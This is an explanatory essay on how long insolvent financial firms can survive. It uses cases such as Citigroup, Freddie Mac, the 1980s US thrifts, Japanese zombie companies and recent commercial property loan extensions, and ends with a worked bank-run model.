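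The allowance for loan losses was the largest source of delay. Under the rule then in force, a bank could set money aside only for losses that were probable and had already occurred, even if it expected many more. Suppose a bank has lent $200 million and expects 6% of the loans to default over their lives, with half of each one lost, for a total loss of $6 million. If only 1% of the loans are in trouble so far, its allowance may be just $1 million, and its books show the loans at $199 million. A buyer would deduct the whole $6 million and then ask for a further discount in case the losses turned out worse. If that discount were $14 million, the loans would sell for $180 million. The bank's books would overstate the value of the loans by $19 million, even though the bank had followed the rules.

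Many regulators argued that this rule made banks set aside too little in good years and too much in recessions, as Acharya and Ryan (2016) explain. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting standards, replaced the rule in 2016 with one that requires banks to estimate losses over a loan's whole life.

### The changes of April 2009

In early 2009 bankers complained that fair-value rules forced them to record losses based on panic prices. They said the losses used up capital and pushed banks to sell, which lowered prices further. At a hearing on 12 March, members of a House subcommittee told the FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules quickly or Congress would. The board voted for the changes three weeks later and issued them on 9 April.

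One of the changes applied when trading had fallen sharply. In valuing its assets, a bank could then adjust the prices of recent deals or give them less weight, and it could give little weight to a forced sale. For example, a bank that saw a distressed fund sell a mortgage bond for 40 cents on the dollar could now more easily defend its own estimate of 65 cents.

Another change reduced the loss that banks had to subtract from profit when a security's price had fallen for more than a short time. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that now trades at $60, and expects defaults to cost it $15. Under the old rule, once the bank judged the fall more than temporary, it had to subtract the full $40 from its profit. Under the new one, it subtracted only the $15, provided that it did not intend to sell the bond and probably would not have to. The other $25 still reduced the equity on its balance sheet,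 but not its profit. It also had little effect on the capital ratios that regulators used, which at the time excluded such losses on bonds.

The April changes also required listed companies, including banks, to disclose in the notes to their accounts the fair value of their loans and other financial assets every quarter instead of once a year. Investors who distrusted a bank's main figures could therefore compare them with the fair values more often.

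The bankers' main argument for relief was weak. According to *What the financial crisis teaches us*, there is little evidence that banks systematically sold assets at fire-sale prices, and commercial banks bought more mortgage-backed and similar securities in the crisis than they sold. But the new rules cannot explain why accounts looked healthy before the crash, because the FASB issued them seven months after Lehman's bankruptcy. They matter only to whether the surviving banks were insolvent, and for how long.

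### Hidden losses or poorer prospects

Between 2007 and early 2009, American banks' shares lost well over half their value, while their reported equity barely fell. One explanation is that the accounts hid enormous losses. The economists Harry Huizinga and Luc Laeven tested this by estimating how much investors discounted each type of asset.

Suppose two banks each report $100 billion of assets and are alike except that one owns $10 billion of mortgage bonds and the other $30 billion. If investors value the first bank's assets at $99 billion and the second's at $96 billion, the extra $20 billion of mortgage bonds is associated with a $3 billion lower valuation, which implies a 15% discount on the bonds' book value. With many banks and several kinds of asset, a statistical regression can estimate all the discounts together.

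*Accounting Discretion of Banks During a Financial Crisis* (2009) found that investors discounted real estate loans and mortgage bonds far more than the banks' accounts did, especially once the mortgage crisis had begun. The published version, Huizinga and Laeven's *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis* (2012), found that the overvaluation was greatest at bigger banks. Banks with many mortgage bonds also set aside less for bad loans, though banks preparing for trouble would be expected to set aside more. Distressed banks classified their mortgage bonds in ways that raised the bonds' book value.

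The choice of classification is the strongest evidence of deliberate delay, because it does not depend on how share prices are interpreted. The estimated discounts are more open to dispute. A bank with many mortgages in 2008 probably had worse prospects than a bank with few, since it could expect to make fewer new loans and might face lawsuits over the old ones. Investors would then pay less for its shares even if its loans were all valued correctly, and the regression would count the difference as a discount on the loans.

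Charles Calomiris and Doron Nissim studied that possibility in *Crisis-related shifts in the market valuation of banking activities* (2014). They looked at the market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of a bank's shares divided by the equity in its accounts. This ratio can fall without any hidden loss. Suppose a bank has $100 of equity, earns $15 a year and has investors who want a 10% return. Its shares are worth $150, so the ratio is 1.5. If its yearly earnings drop permanently to $7, its shares are worth $70 and the ratio is 0.7, even though none of its loans has lost value.

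Calomiris and Nissim concluded that late recognition of losses could not explain the size or duration of the fall in banks' ratio of market value to book equity. They attributed most of the lasting decline to the reduced value of customer relationships and other opportunities to earn money, and to possible obligations missing from the accounts. Cheap deposits, for example, are worth less to a bank when interest rates are close to zero. The persistence of the low ratios supports this conclusion, because when a hidden loss eventually reaches the accounts, book equity falls and the ratio should recover. Bank shares were still cheap relative to book equity years later, when banks had already written off most of their bad mortgages.

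The high ratios before the crisis may also have had little to do with the quality of the banks' assets. According to a summary by the research institute AIER, Andrew Atkeson and three other economists found that the ratio was about one until the 1990s, rose to between two and three before the crash, and then fell back to about one. They pointed to government guarantees as a main reason for the change.

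Both sets of findings can be right. Huizinga and Laeven showed that some banks used their accounting discretion to make their finances look better, while Calomiris and Nissim showed that this was not the main reason for the low share prices. Neither finding shows how many banks were insolvent, partly because share prices may include the hope of official help. The 2009 paper found smaller discounts at distressed banks, which it attributed to the greater benefit they drew from the public safety net. Lai and Ye (2020) tried to measure this benefit for 565 listed American banks between 1990 and 2012. In their model, the expectation that regulators would be slow to close a failing bank accounted for 17% of a bank's share value on average, and all of it in some cases.

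The 2009 paper also found that bank shares rose when the accounting rules were relaxed, most of all at banks that held many mortgage bonds. Investors were reacting to news of the change, so the new figures could not have misled them. They may have expected the change to delay regulators' demands for new capital, which would have diluted their shares.

### The claim that Citigroup was insolvent

In January 2009 the economist Nouriel Roubini estimated that losses on American loans and securities could reach $3.6 trillion, half of them at US banks and brokers. These firms had about $1.4 trillion of capital, so he called the US banking system effectively insolvent. The same month Paul Krugman's New York Times column described an imaginary New York bank with $2 trillion of assets on its books and $1.9 trillion of debts. However, $400 billion of those assets would sell for no more than $200 billion.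 He called the bank a zombie that stayed open only because people expected the government to rescue it.

Most readers would have thought of Citigroup, which had assets of $1.9 trillion. Some of its mortgage risk had indeed been hidden. It had sold liquidity puts, which were promises to buy the debts of certain off-balance-sheet funds if other buyers disappeared. Acharya and Ryan note that Citigroup's own directors and regulators did not know about these puts. In November 2007 Citigroup disclosed about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, much more than it had disclosed the month before. It lost $27.7 billion in 2008. Its shares fell from about $55 in the spring of 2007 to briefly below $1 in March 2009.

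By early 2009, Citigroup depended on public support. The Treasury bought $25 billion of its preferred shares in October 2008 and another $20 billion after a run on the bank in November. The government also agreed to bear most of the losses beyond a certain amount on about $300 billion of its assets, and the FDIC guaranteed some of its new debt. In February 2009 the Treasury agreed to exchange up to $25 billion of its preferred shares for common shares, which would give the government about a third of the company.

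The Federal Reserve and other regulators then ran a stress test on the 19 largest bank holding companies, which owned about two thirds of the banking system's assets. In the adverse scenario, house prices fell another 22% in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. Examiners estimated each company's losses and earnings for those two years and assessed whether it would still have enough capital at the end. On 7 May, the regulators published the results, which estimated losses of about $600 billion, and told ten companies to raise a total of $75 billion. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors.

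For loans that banks meant to keep, examiners counted two years of expected losses rather than the price a buyer would have paid, so the test did not measure solvency at fair value. Its figures still help show how close Citigroup would have been to insolvency without the government's money.

| Citigroup | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Equity in the accounts, end of 2008 | 142 |
| Less the Treasury's capital | −45 |
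| Less losses in the adverse scenario, 2009–2010 | −105 |
| Plus earnings available to absorb them | 49 |
| Equity left | 41 |
| Less goodwill and deferred tax assets | −72 |
| Equity without them | −31 |

Goodwill is what a company paid for past acquisitions above the value of their identifiable assets, and deferred tax assets are future tax savings that depend mostly on the bank making profits again. Neither would have been worth much to the creditors of a failed bank. Without these assets and public money, Citigroup would have been solvent by about $25 billion on its end-of-2008 figures, but insolvent in the adverse scenario.

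Citigroup could easily have been insolvent at fair value. It had nearly $700 billion of loans, and a further 4% discount on them would have used up the $25 billion. Loans to heavily indebted companies were selling for less than 70 cents on the dollar that winter. Krugman and Roubini therefore had good grounds to think that Citigroup was insolvent at early 2009 prices, although nobody could prove it, for the same reason that nobody could settle what Lehman's property was worth.

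### What happened next

Losses on the loans turned out much smaller than Roubini had feared. The thousands of banks that the FDIC insures wrote off roughly $375 billion of loans in total in 2009 and 2010. The stress test had allowed for well over $400 billion in loan losses at the 19 largest companies alone. Unemployment in 2010 averaged 9.6%, and house prices fell by much less than 22% in 2009.

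The ten companies that needed capital added more than $77 billion by November 2009, and only GMAC, which financed car sales, had to get capital from the Treasury. In December 2009, Citigroup repaid $20 billion and gave up the government's guarantee on its assets, under which the government had never paid for a loss. Citigroup earned $10.6 billion in 2010. The Treasury sold its last ordinary shares in the company that December and made about $12 billion on its investment.

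A claim in early 2009 that Citigroup's assets would never bring in enough to cover its debts was probably wrong, but the support changed the result. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and bought more than a trillion dollars of mortgage bonds, which raised the value of banks' assets and helped borrowers keep paying. Guarantees let Citigroup borrow cheaply until it had earned enough to recover. Nobody can know how large its losses would have been if it had collapsed in November 2008 and other large banks had followed.

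The claim that Citigroup could not have survived on its own is much safer, because the bank had already suffered a run and needed public money twice in three months. But this claim is a prediction of cash-flow insolvency, and the rescue prevented anyone from seeing whether it was right.

Someone who bet against Citigroup's shares in 2007 was right within two years, because the shares lost more than 90% of their value and had not recovered by the end of 2010, but a forecast of bankruptcy would have been wrong because Citigroup never went bankrupt. Its case also gives little support to the idea that a firm can look healthy for years while insolvent. The earliest plausible date for its insolvency is the autumn of 2008, a year after it disclosed its subprime exposure, and newspaper columnists were discussing whether it was insolvent within months of that date.

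### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee bonds made from them, had private shareholders but an implicit promise of government support. Freddie Mac published fair-value accounts alongside its ordinary ones, so it is unusually easy to find when it became insolvent. Its quarterly report showed that on 31 March 2008 its assets at fair value were worth about $5 billion less than its debts, although its ordinary accounts still showed billions of dollars of equity. In July the two companies' regulator said that both had adequate capital. On 6 September it placed them in conservatorship, a form of government control meant to restore a company to health. By then Freddie Mac had been insolvent by its own published figures for a little over five months.

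Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in conservatorship far longer than they were insolvent before it. Investors have known since September 2008 that the companies' survival depends on the government. The two companies drew about $191 billion from the Treasury, and by 2019 they had paid it about $300 billion in dividends. From 2012 the Treasury took nearly all their profits, so they could not rebuild their capital until it relaxed the terms in 2019. By late 2025 they had a combined net worth of more than $170 billion, but the Treasury's claim, which ranks ahead of the private shareholders' claims, was about twice that. The Trump administration discussed selling shares in them to the public in 2025. In 2026, 18 years after the rescue, they were still in conservatorship and still backed a large part of the American mortgage market.

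## American thrifts in the 1980s and Japanese borrowers in the 1990s

IndyMac was insolvent for eleven months at most. In the 1980s, hundreds of other thrifts stayed open for years while insolvent, and in the 1990s, Japanese banks kept lending to companies that had little hope of repaying them. These episodes may help defend an overdue forecast of collapse, depending on who kept the firms going and how much outsiders knew.

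### Old mortgages and new interest rates

In 1980 the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), a government fund, insured about 4,000 thrifts. The thrifts took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money to home buyers for decades at fixed rates. When interest rates soared, thrifts had to pay savers more while their old mortgages earned the same. They earned a combined $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the decade's bank failures.

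The mortgages also lost value. In the FDIC's example, a $100,000 loan paying 8% would sell for only $80,000 because buyers could earn more elsewhere. A thrift with $100 million of such loans and $95 million of deposits had $5 million of equity on its books, but at fair value it was insolvent by $15 million, even if every borrower paid on time.

The table below counts thrifts with negative tangible capital, which is equity minus goodwill and other intangible assets. The counts still use the book value of mortgages, so they probably miss many thrifts that were insolvent at fair value in 1981 and 1982.

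| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets ($ billion) | Failures during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 1981 | 112 | 28.5 | 34 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 73 |
| 1983 | 515 | 284.6 | 51 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360.2 | 26 |
| 1985 | 705 | 358.3 | 54 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343.1 | 65 |
| 1987 | 672 | 353.8 | 59 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | 190 |

Only 226 thrifts failed or merged in 1985 and 1986. Even if all 226 were among the 695 that were insolvent at the end of 1984, the other 469 were still open two years later. Some of those had probably recovered, but the total number of insolvent thrifts barely fell.

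### Why regulators kept them open

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the FSLIC had only $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money and did not want to alarm people by closing many thrifts at once. Many officials also thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, an assistant Treasury secretary, argued that borrowers paid thrifts in cash, while thrifts merely credited much of the interest they owed to savers' accounts. He had a point, because a thrift that was insolvent at fair value could still meet every withdrawal as long as savers left their interest in place and new deposits arrived.

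The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts and ran the FSLIC, lowered their capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. It applied the percentage to average deposits over five years, which favoured fast-growing thrifts. If a thrift's deposits rose from $100 million to $500 million in equal yearly steps, the average was $300 million, so the thrift needed only $9 million, or 1.8% of its current deposits. New thrifts had 20 years to reach the full requirement. An owner could start a thrift with $2 million and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year.

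The Bank Board also let thrifts report more capital than they had. A thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecorded part as an asset. It could also count any increase in the appraised value of its own premises as capital.

The most important change was to the accounting for goodwill. Suppose a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one that had the $80,000 mortgage from the FDIC's example and owed a saver $100,000. The buyer recorded the $20,000 shortfall as goodwill, which from July 1982 it could write off over as many as 40 years, at $500 a year. Because the borrower would eventually repay the full $100,000, the buyer also recorded the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. The takeover therefore added $1,500 a year to the buyer's reported profit for a decade. Thrifts' goodwill rose from $7.9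 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two thirds of the industry's regulatory capital.

The Bank Board could not act until a thrift was insolvent under these lenient rules. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts were insolvent by that measure, about a tenth of the number with negative tangible capital. For several years, then, the official measure of capital made hundreds of insolvent firms look solvent, as people say accounts did before 2008. But it misled few people in the industry for long. The trade press was discussing thrifts' losses in 1981, and later in the decade insolvent thrifts had to pay more than solvent ones to attract deposits.

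### Insured savers and owners with little to lose

Savers kept their money in insolvent thrifts because the government guaranteed it. In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 an account and began to remove the ceilings on deposit interest rates. Brokers then moved large sums to whichever thrifts paid the highest rates, and in 1983 and 1984 thrifts took in more than $120 billion of new money. Aggressive thrifts in Texas paid about one percentage point more than commercial banks for large deposits. Healthy Texas banks had to raise their own rates by half a point or more to compete, a cost that bankers called the Texas premium.

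Deposit insurance also gave the owners of an insolvent thrift a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift has $100 million of assets and $105 million of insured deposits, and can finance a property development that is equally likely to gain $15 million or lose $25 million. The project loses $5 million on average, so the owner of a healthy thrift would refuse it. The owner of this thrift gets $10 million if the project succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, because his shares were already worthless. The insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $15 million. The economist Edward Kane, author of *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989), called such thrifts zombies, and other economists later used the word for companies that banks keep alive.

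Congress and the Bank Board made this kind of gamble easier. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 allowed thrifts to lend developers the full appraised value of a project. In 1982 the Bank Board stopped requiring a thrift to have at least 400 shareholders, so one person could own it. Regulators approved nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986, some for property developers with obvious conflicts of interest. The industry's assets grew 56% in the three years to the end of 1985.

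Construction loans produced profits on paper as soon as a thrift made them. If a developer wanted $1 million for two years at 12% interest, with a 4% fee, the thrift would lend $1.28 million and immediately pay itself the extra $280,000 in interest and fees. It recorded the fee as income before the developer had paid anything, and if the thrift grew fast enough, fees on new loans could hide defaults on old ones. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from $13 million of assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984. Some owners committed fraud, but the FDIC thinks most thrifts were free of serious fraud and lacked the skill to judge construction projects.

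The final bill was about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. The FDIC concluded that the government could have avoided much of this by protecting depositors in the early 1980s. But the difference between $25 billion and $160 billion overstates the cost of waiting, because property prices in the Southwest collapsed in the middle of the decade and hurt commercial banks too, and some of the thrifts that failed later were still solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist. The number of insolvent thrifts did not fall much until 1988, when the Bank Board disposed of 222, mostly by issuing notes and guarantees and offering tax breaks. Congress did not create an agency with enough money to close the rest until 1989, under a new president.

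### Japanese banks and their failing borrowers

Japanese share prices fell by about 60% in the three years after their peak in 1989. Commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many companies had borrowed against land, and their banks now had to decide whether to call in loans that the companies could not repay.

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, explain why Japanese banks so often lent more to failing borrowers instead of writing off their loans. International rules required a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, and writing off a loan reduced that capital. Suppose a bank had lent ¥10 billion to a failing builder. If it did nothing, it would usually have to classify the loan as at risk and set aside 70% of it, or ¥7 billion. If it restructured the loan, perhaps by cutting the interest rate, it could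 use a milder category that required at most 15%, or ¥1.5 billion. The bank would lose some interest income but set aside at least ¥5.5 billion less, which mattered most to a bank already close to the minimum.

Regulators rarely interfered. In an earlier version of their work, Caballero and colleagues observed that most large Japanese banks met the capital rules only because inspections were lax. Banks that cut off customers also risked blame for deepening the recession, and from 1998 the government pressed them to lend more to small and medium-sized companies. In 1997 the Ministry of Finance still insisted that banks would need no public money.

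Another study, by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, found that between 1993 and 1999 bank lending to poorly performing companies often increased. A company's main bank was more likely than its other banks to lend to it during bad periods, especially if the bank itself was weak or belonged to the same business group.

### Finding zombies from their interest payments

Banks do not announce which customers they are subsidising, so Caballero and colleagues looked for companies that paid implausibly little interest. They first calculated the least that even an excellent borrower could expect to pay:

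minimum interest = short-term bank loans × short-term prime rate + long-term bank loans × average long-term prime rate over five years + bonds × lowest rate on any recent convertible bond.

The prime rate is what banks charge their best customers. Convertible bonds pay low interest because their holders can exchange them for shares. The next step compares this minimum with what the company actually paid:

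interest rate gap = (interest paid − minimum interest) ÷ total debt.

Suppose a company has ¥10 billion of short-term loans at a minimum rate of 2%, ¥20 billion of long-term loans at 3% and ¥10 billion of bonds at 1%. Its minimum interest is ¥0.9 billion. If it paid only ¥0.7 billion, the shortfall is 0.5% of its debt, so its gap is −0.5% and the method classifies it as a zombie for that year. Caballero and colleagues deliberately ignored profits because they wanted to test whether zombies harmed their industries. If they had defined zombies as unprofitable companies, industries full of zombies would have looked weak by definition.

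They applied the method to between 1,844 and 2,506 listed companies a year from 1981 to 2002. Until 1993, zombies made up 5% to 15% of the companies. The share exceeded 25% in every year after 1994 and reached about 30% in the early 2000s. Many zombies were small, so together they held only about 15% of the companies' assets. In manufacturing, where companies faced foreign competitors, the zombies' share of assets rose from an average of 3% in 1981–1993 to 10% in 1996–2002. In construction, it rose from 4% to 20%.

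The method can misclassify a sound company as a zombie if the company borrows below the prime rate, although it did so for only one of 26 companies with very high credit ratings. It also misses zombies whose banks lend to them at normal rates so that they can repay older loans, and it overlooked many companies on a published list of troubled borrowers. The true share of zombies may therefore have been larger.

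Subsidised credit does not prove that a company is insolvent, and a company could count as a zombie for only one year. When Caballero and colleagues counted only companies that had been zombies for three years in a row, the zombies' share of assets in 2002 was 9% rather than 15%. Even so, many companies received subsidised credit for years. Few were secret, since a search of Japanese business newspapers from 1990 to 2004 found 120 clearly described rescues, including 44 in which banks forgave debt and 36 in which they cut interest.

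### The harm to healthy competitors

A company that would otherwise have closed keeps selling its products and employing its workers. This lowers the prices its competitors can charge and raises the wages they have to pay, so they have less reason to expand. Caballero and colleagues estimated that when zombies' share of an industry's assets was ten percentage points higher, a healthy company's yearly investment was lower by about 2.3% of its capital stock. Typical investment rates among healthy companies outside manufacturing were between 9% and 22%. In wholesale trade, the rise in zombies reduced a typical healthy company's investment over ten years by about 43% of its capital stock, more than three and a half years of its usual investment.

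Caballero and colleagues compared healthy companies with zombies in the same industry and year, because a slump in an industry could both create zombies and discourage investment, even if the zombies did no harm. Healthy companies invested less relative to zombies where zombies were more common. The evidence on hiring weakened when the comparison also allowed for each company's sales growth. The investment result is somewhat uncertain too, because a slump might hurt a healthy company more than one whose bank protects it. Counting only the part of the effect that the comparison with zombies supports, the loss in wholesale trade was 17% of the capital stock, more than a year's investment.

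### Reasons to wait

A lender may recover more by waiting, even if it isn't trying to hide a loss. In *Pretend or Amend?*, a study of commercial property loans, Federal Reserve economist Glancy (2026) assumes that foreclosure costs about 24% of a building's value. Suppose a bank has lent $10 million against a building now worth $9 million. If it forecloses now, it recovers $6.84 million. If it extends the loan for a year, the building is equally likely to rise to $10 million or fall to $8 million. If the value rises, the owner sells and repays the $10 million. If it falls, the bank forecloses and gets $6.08 million. The bank's average recovery from waiting is $8.04 million, $1.2 million more than from foreclosing at once, even though the building's average value is still $9 million.

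A bank gains less from extending a loan if the owner expects to lose the building anyway and stops maintaining it. It gains more if other lenders are foreclosing, because buyers become scarce and prices drop further. But a bank that keeps extending loans can end up with many due in the same year, and may then have to foreclose on them together.

The thrift crisis offers some support for being patient with insolvent firms. Interest rates dropped sharply in 1983 and many traditional thrifts became profitable again, as the officials who called the losses temporary had predicted. But thrifts that were still insolvent after rates fell held 35% of the industry's assets, and the Bank Board let them grow along with the rest. The FDIC had a similar problem with mutual savings banks, which had also financed old mortgages with short-term deposits. It let some operate with too little capital, but it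 restricted their growth and had enough money to close the worst. Some later got into trouble with poor investments, but they cost a small fraction of what the thrifts did.

### American commercial property since 2022

U.S. banks now face similar choices over loans on offices and other commercial buildings. These loans usually fall due before the owner has repaid much of the debt, so the owner has to refinance. Since 2022, higher interest rates and remote work have reduced the value of many buildings, and some owners can no longer borrow enough to repay the old loan. The bank can then foreclose and record a loss, or extend the loan. Critics call it "extend and pretend" when a bank extends a loan to avoid foreclosing and recording a loss.

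Crosignani and Prazad (2024), in *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market*, studied 22 large banks using confidential data on individual loans. They called a loan distressed if its building earned less than when the bank made the loan. They adjusted each bank's capital for unrecorded losses on its securities, then compared weakly and strongly capitalized banks that had lent on similar buildings in the same zip code. The weak banks were 0.2 percentage points more likely to extend a distressed loan, compared with an average chance of 2.2%, and their estimates of default risk were 0.9 points lower, compared with an average estimate of 4.8%. Crosignani and Prazad found no such pattern before 2022, when the banks had smaller unrecorded losses.

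An earlier version of *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market* estimated that loan extensions had reduced new commercial property lending by about 5%, and that loans due within three years were equal to 27% of the banks' capital. The abstract of the June 2026 revision keeps the main finding but no longer gives either figure. Brown, Huther and Whitaker (2025), writing in the American Bankers Association's journal, objected that capital requirements vary among banks, so dividing 22 banks into strong and weak probably also sorts them by size. The paper's comparison of similar buildings does not remove that problem, because it controls for differences between loans but not for every difference between banks.

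Glancy proposed another way to tell whether a bank only wants to postpone a loss or expects repayment. In the first case, it has to offer its weakest borrowers easy terms, because they would otherwise default. In the second, it will ask them for more, such as part of the principal.

Banks with more than $100 billion of assets extended roughly half of the loans that came due between 2023 and 2025, about the same as before the pandemic. They became less willing to extend loans on buildings with low incomes, and charged more when they did. About 20% of the extended loans with the least income relative to their size came with a repayment of at least 5% of the debt, up from under 10% before the pandemic. Within six quarters, borrowers had repaid 58% of the extended loans, compared with 52% of other loans that came due. Banks with little spare capital behaved much like the rest, though there were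 too few banks to be sure.

Glancy gives better evidence of how much pretending there was overall, because he examined the terms of the extensions and followed the loans for up to six quarters afterwards. By then about 31% were still outstanding because banks had extended them again, much the same share as before the pandemic. His findings are compatible with the small difference that Crosignani and Prazad found between weak and strong banks, but they don't cover smaller banks. Regional banks hold almost a third of American commercial mortgages by value, and they do not report individual loans to regulators as the largest banks do.

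Hinzen, Severino and Van Nieuwerburgh (2025), in *Too-Many-to-Ignore*, filled that gap with county property records. They estimated each building's value by adjusting its last sale price for the change in local prices for that type of building. For example, if an office sold for $10 million with a $7 million loan, and local office prices then fell by 30%, the loan would equal the building's estimated value. They counted a loan as distressed if it exceeded 95% of that estimate. At both regional and large banks, distressed loans were about four times as common as delinquent loans. Regional banks were also less likely than large banks to ask the owners of such buildings to put in more money, as a bank would to avoid a default.

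Many of these borrowers can keep paying as long as their rents hold up, so not all of the distressed loans will lead to losses. Hinzen and colleagues calculated that most banks would still have enough capital if they took the losses implied by current prices, although a further severe fall in prices would leave many regional banks short. The hidden losses are therefore mainly evidence that banks can carry individual loans at full value for years, and much weaker evidence that the banks themselves are insolvent.

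In May 2026, lenders including Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank were selling bad property loans or foreclosing, and some loans sold for as little as 15% of what the borrower owed, according to Bloomberg's *'Extend and Pretend' Era Ends as Real Estate Lenders Take Losses* (2026). In June, Mellow's *A Commercial Real Estate Reckoning in the Making* (2026) reported that late payments on office loans had reached a record, though competition among lenders softened the effect. Some of these losses took about four years to arrive. Investors reacted sooner, and shares of companies that own commercial buildings, especially offices, had fallen heavily from January 2022.

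## Why some insolvent firms lasted years and others weeks

Lehman Brothers may have been insolvent for only a week, while hundreds of thrifts stayed open for most of a decade after their losses. The table gives the three dates for each case discussed so far. An asterisk marks a loss date that is open to dispute.

| Firm | Loss date | Recognition date | End date | Main funding | What ended the wait |
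|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Century | Mid-2006 at the earliest* | February 2007 | April 2007 | Short-term bank credit | Lenders left after it announced errors in its accounts |
| Lehman Brothers | September 2008* | June 2008 | September 2008 | Repos, often overnight | Repo lenders and clearing banks withdrew |
| IndyMac | August 2007 to spring 2008* | May 2008 | July 2008 | Deposits, mostly insured | Savers withdrew and the regulator closed it |
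| Freddie Mac | By March 2008 | Its report for that quarter | September 2008 | Bonds with implicit government backing | The regulator took control |
| Citigroup | Autumn 2008, if ever* | November 2007 | Rescued from October 2008 | Deposits and market borrowing | Public capital and guarantees, then profits |
| MBIA | October 2007 at the earliest* | Early 2008 | Still operating | Premiums paid early, claims due over decades | Nothing so far |
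| Insolvent thrifts | 1980 to 1982 for many | 1981 in the trade press, later in official accounts | Mostly 1988 and after | Insured deposits | Lower interest rates, or public money to close them |
| Japanese zombie companies | From the early 1990s* | Varied | Many still going in 2002 | Loans their banks kept renewing | Often nothing by 2002 |

Neither the size of the shortfall nor secrecy explains which firms lasted. Lehman's assets and debts were nearly equal when it failed, whereas a thrift full of old 8% mortgages could owe its savers almost a fifth more than its loans would fetch. Lehman also hid its shortage of cash and still failed within months, while the thrifts and many of the Japanese companies lasted for years even though newspapers openly discussed them.

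The insolvent firms that lasted had creditors who could not demand their money back or chose not to. MBIA's policyholders had no loan to call in, and the government guaranteed the thrifts' deposits. Japanese banks could have called in their loans to insolvent borrowers, but that would have exposed the banks' own lack of capital. New Century and Lehman owed money to lenders who could withdraw their funding within days or weeks and had good reason to.

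IndyMac had insured deposits and still lasted less than a year. It depended on a constant supply of new brokered deposits, and the FDIC, unlike the thrifts' insurer in the 1980s, had enough money to close it.

### Two firms with the same shortfall

Suppose a securities dealer and a thrift are equally insolvent. Each has assets worth 90 at fair value, including 10 in cash, and debts of 95. The dealer owes 60 of its 95 in loans that come up for renewal every week, and its noncash assets would take months to sell. It therefore fails if lenders owed more than 10, about a sixth of the weekly loans, refuse to renew. Even if lenders owed only 2% of the original 60 leave each week, they withdraw 1.2 a week and the cash runs out in the ninth week.

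The thrift owes all 95 to insured savers, who leave their money in place. It earns 5% on assets of 90, or 4.5 a year, and pays 4% on deposits of 95, or 3.8. Ignoring staff and building costs, it has a surplus of 0.7 a year and can keep operating indefinitely. If it reinvests the surplus at 5%, it becomes solvent again in the seventh year.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much of this depends on funding:

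- **The thrift has to pay 6% for deposits.** Its interest bill rises to 5.7 and it loses 1.2 in the first year. Its cash lasts a little over seven years. If it can attract new deposits, growth of about 1.3% in the first year covers the loss, though its debts then grow too.
- **The thrift's deposits lose their insurance.** All 95 can now leave at short notice, and the thrift fails once just over a tenth of it does. It is more fragile than the dealer.
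- **The dealer's 60 falls due in one payment after five years.** No lender can force it to fail before then if it keeps up the interest. If the 60 instead falls due in equal monthly parts over five years and nobody renews, its cash lasts about ten months.
- **A central bank lends the dealer 50 against its other assets.** It can now repay every weekly lender. It is still insolvent by 5, but a run can no longer close it.
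- **The dealer's assets are worth 100 instead of 90.** It is solvent by 5, yet with the same 10 in cash it still fails when a sixth of its lenders leave, unless it can find someone to lend against its other assets. That should be easier than before, because a new lender can see that the assets cover the debts.

The original dealer might also be able to sell assets quickly at a discount. At 80% of fair value, it would have to sell assets worth 62.5 to repay the 50 it owes its weekly lenders. That would leave assets worth 17.5 for the long-term creditors, who are owed 35 and so would lose half their money. If nobody had run, they would have had 30. Lenders who leave pass the loss to those who stay, so each lender has to guess what the others will do.

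### What each lender expects of the others

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that depositors' guesses about whether others will withdraw can bring down a bank whose loans are all sound. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical version. A bank takes $1 from each of 100 savers and makes an investment that returns $2 per dollar if held for two periods, but only $1 if sold after one. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Twenty-five savers turn out to need their money early, and the other 75 can wait. The bank sells $32 of its investments to pay the 25. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, and each saver who waited gets $1.813.

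If a fraction f of the savers withdraws early, those who wait receive

2 × (1 − 1.28f) ÷ (1 − f).

If 25% of savers withdraw early, those who wait get $1.813 each, so anyone who can wait does better by waiting. If 60% withdraw early, those who wait get only $1.16, less than the $1.28 they could have withdrawn. A saver who expects more than 56.25% to withdraw does better by withdrawing too, so if everyone expects a run, there will be one. By the time 79 savers have asked for $1.28 each, the bank owes them more than it could raise by liquidating all its investments. A run and no run are both stable outcomes, and the model does not predict which will occur or when. Diamond notes that a newspaper story could start a run even among people who knew it was wrong, if they thought others would act on it.

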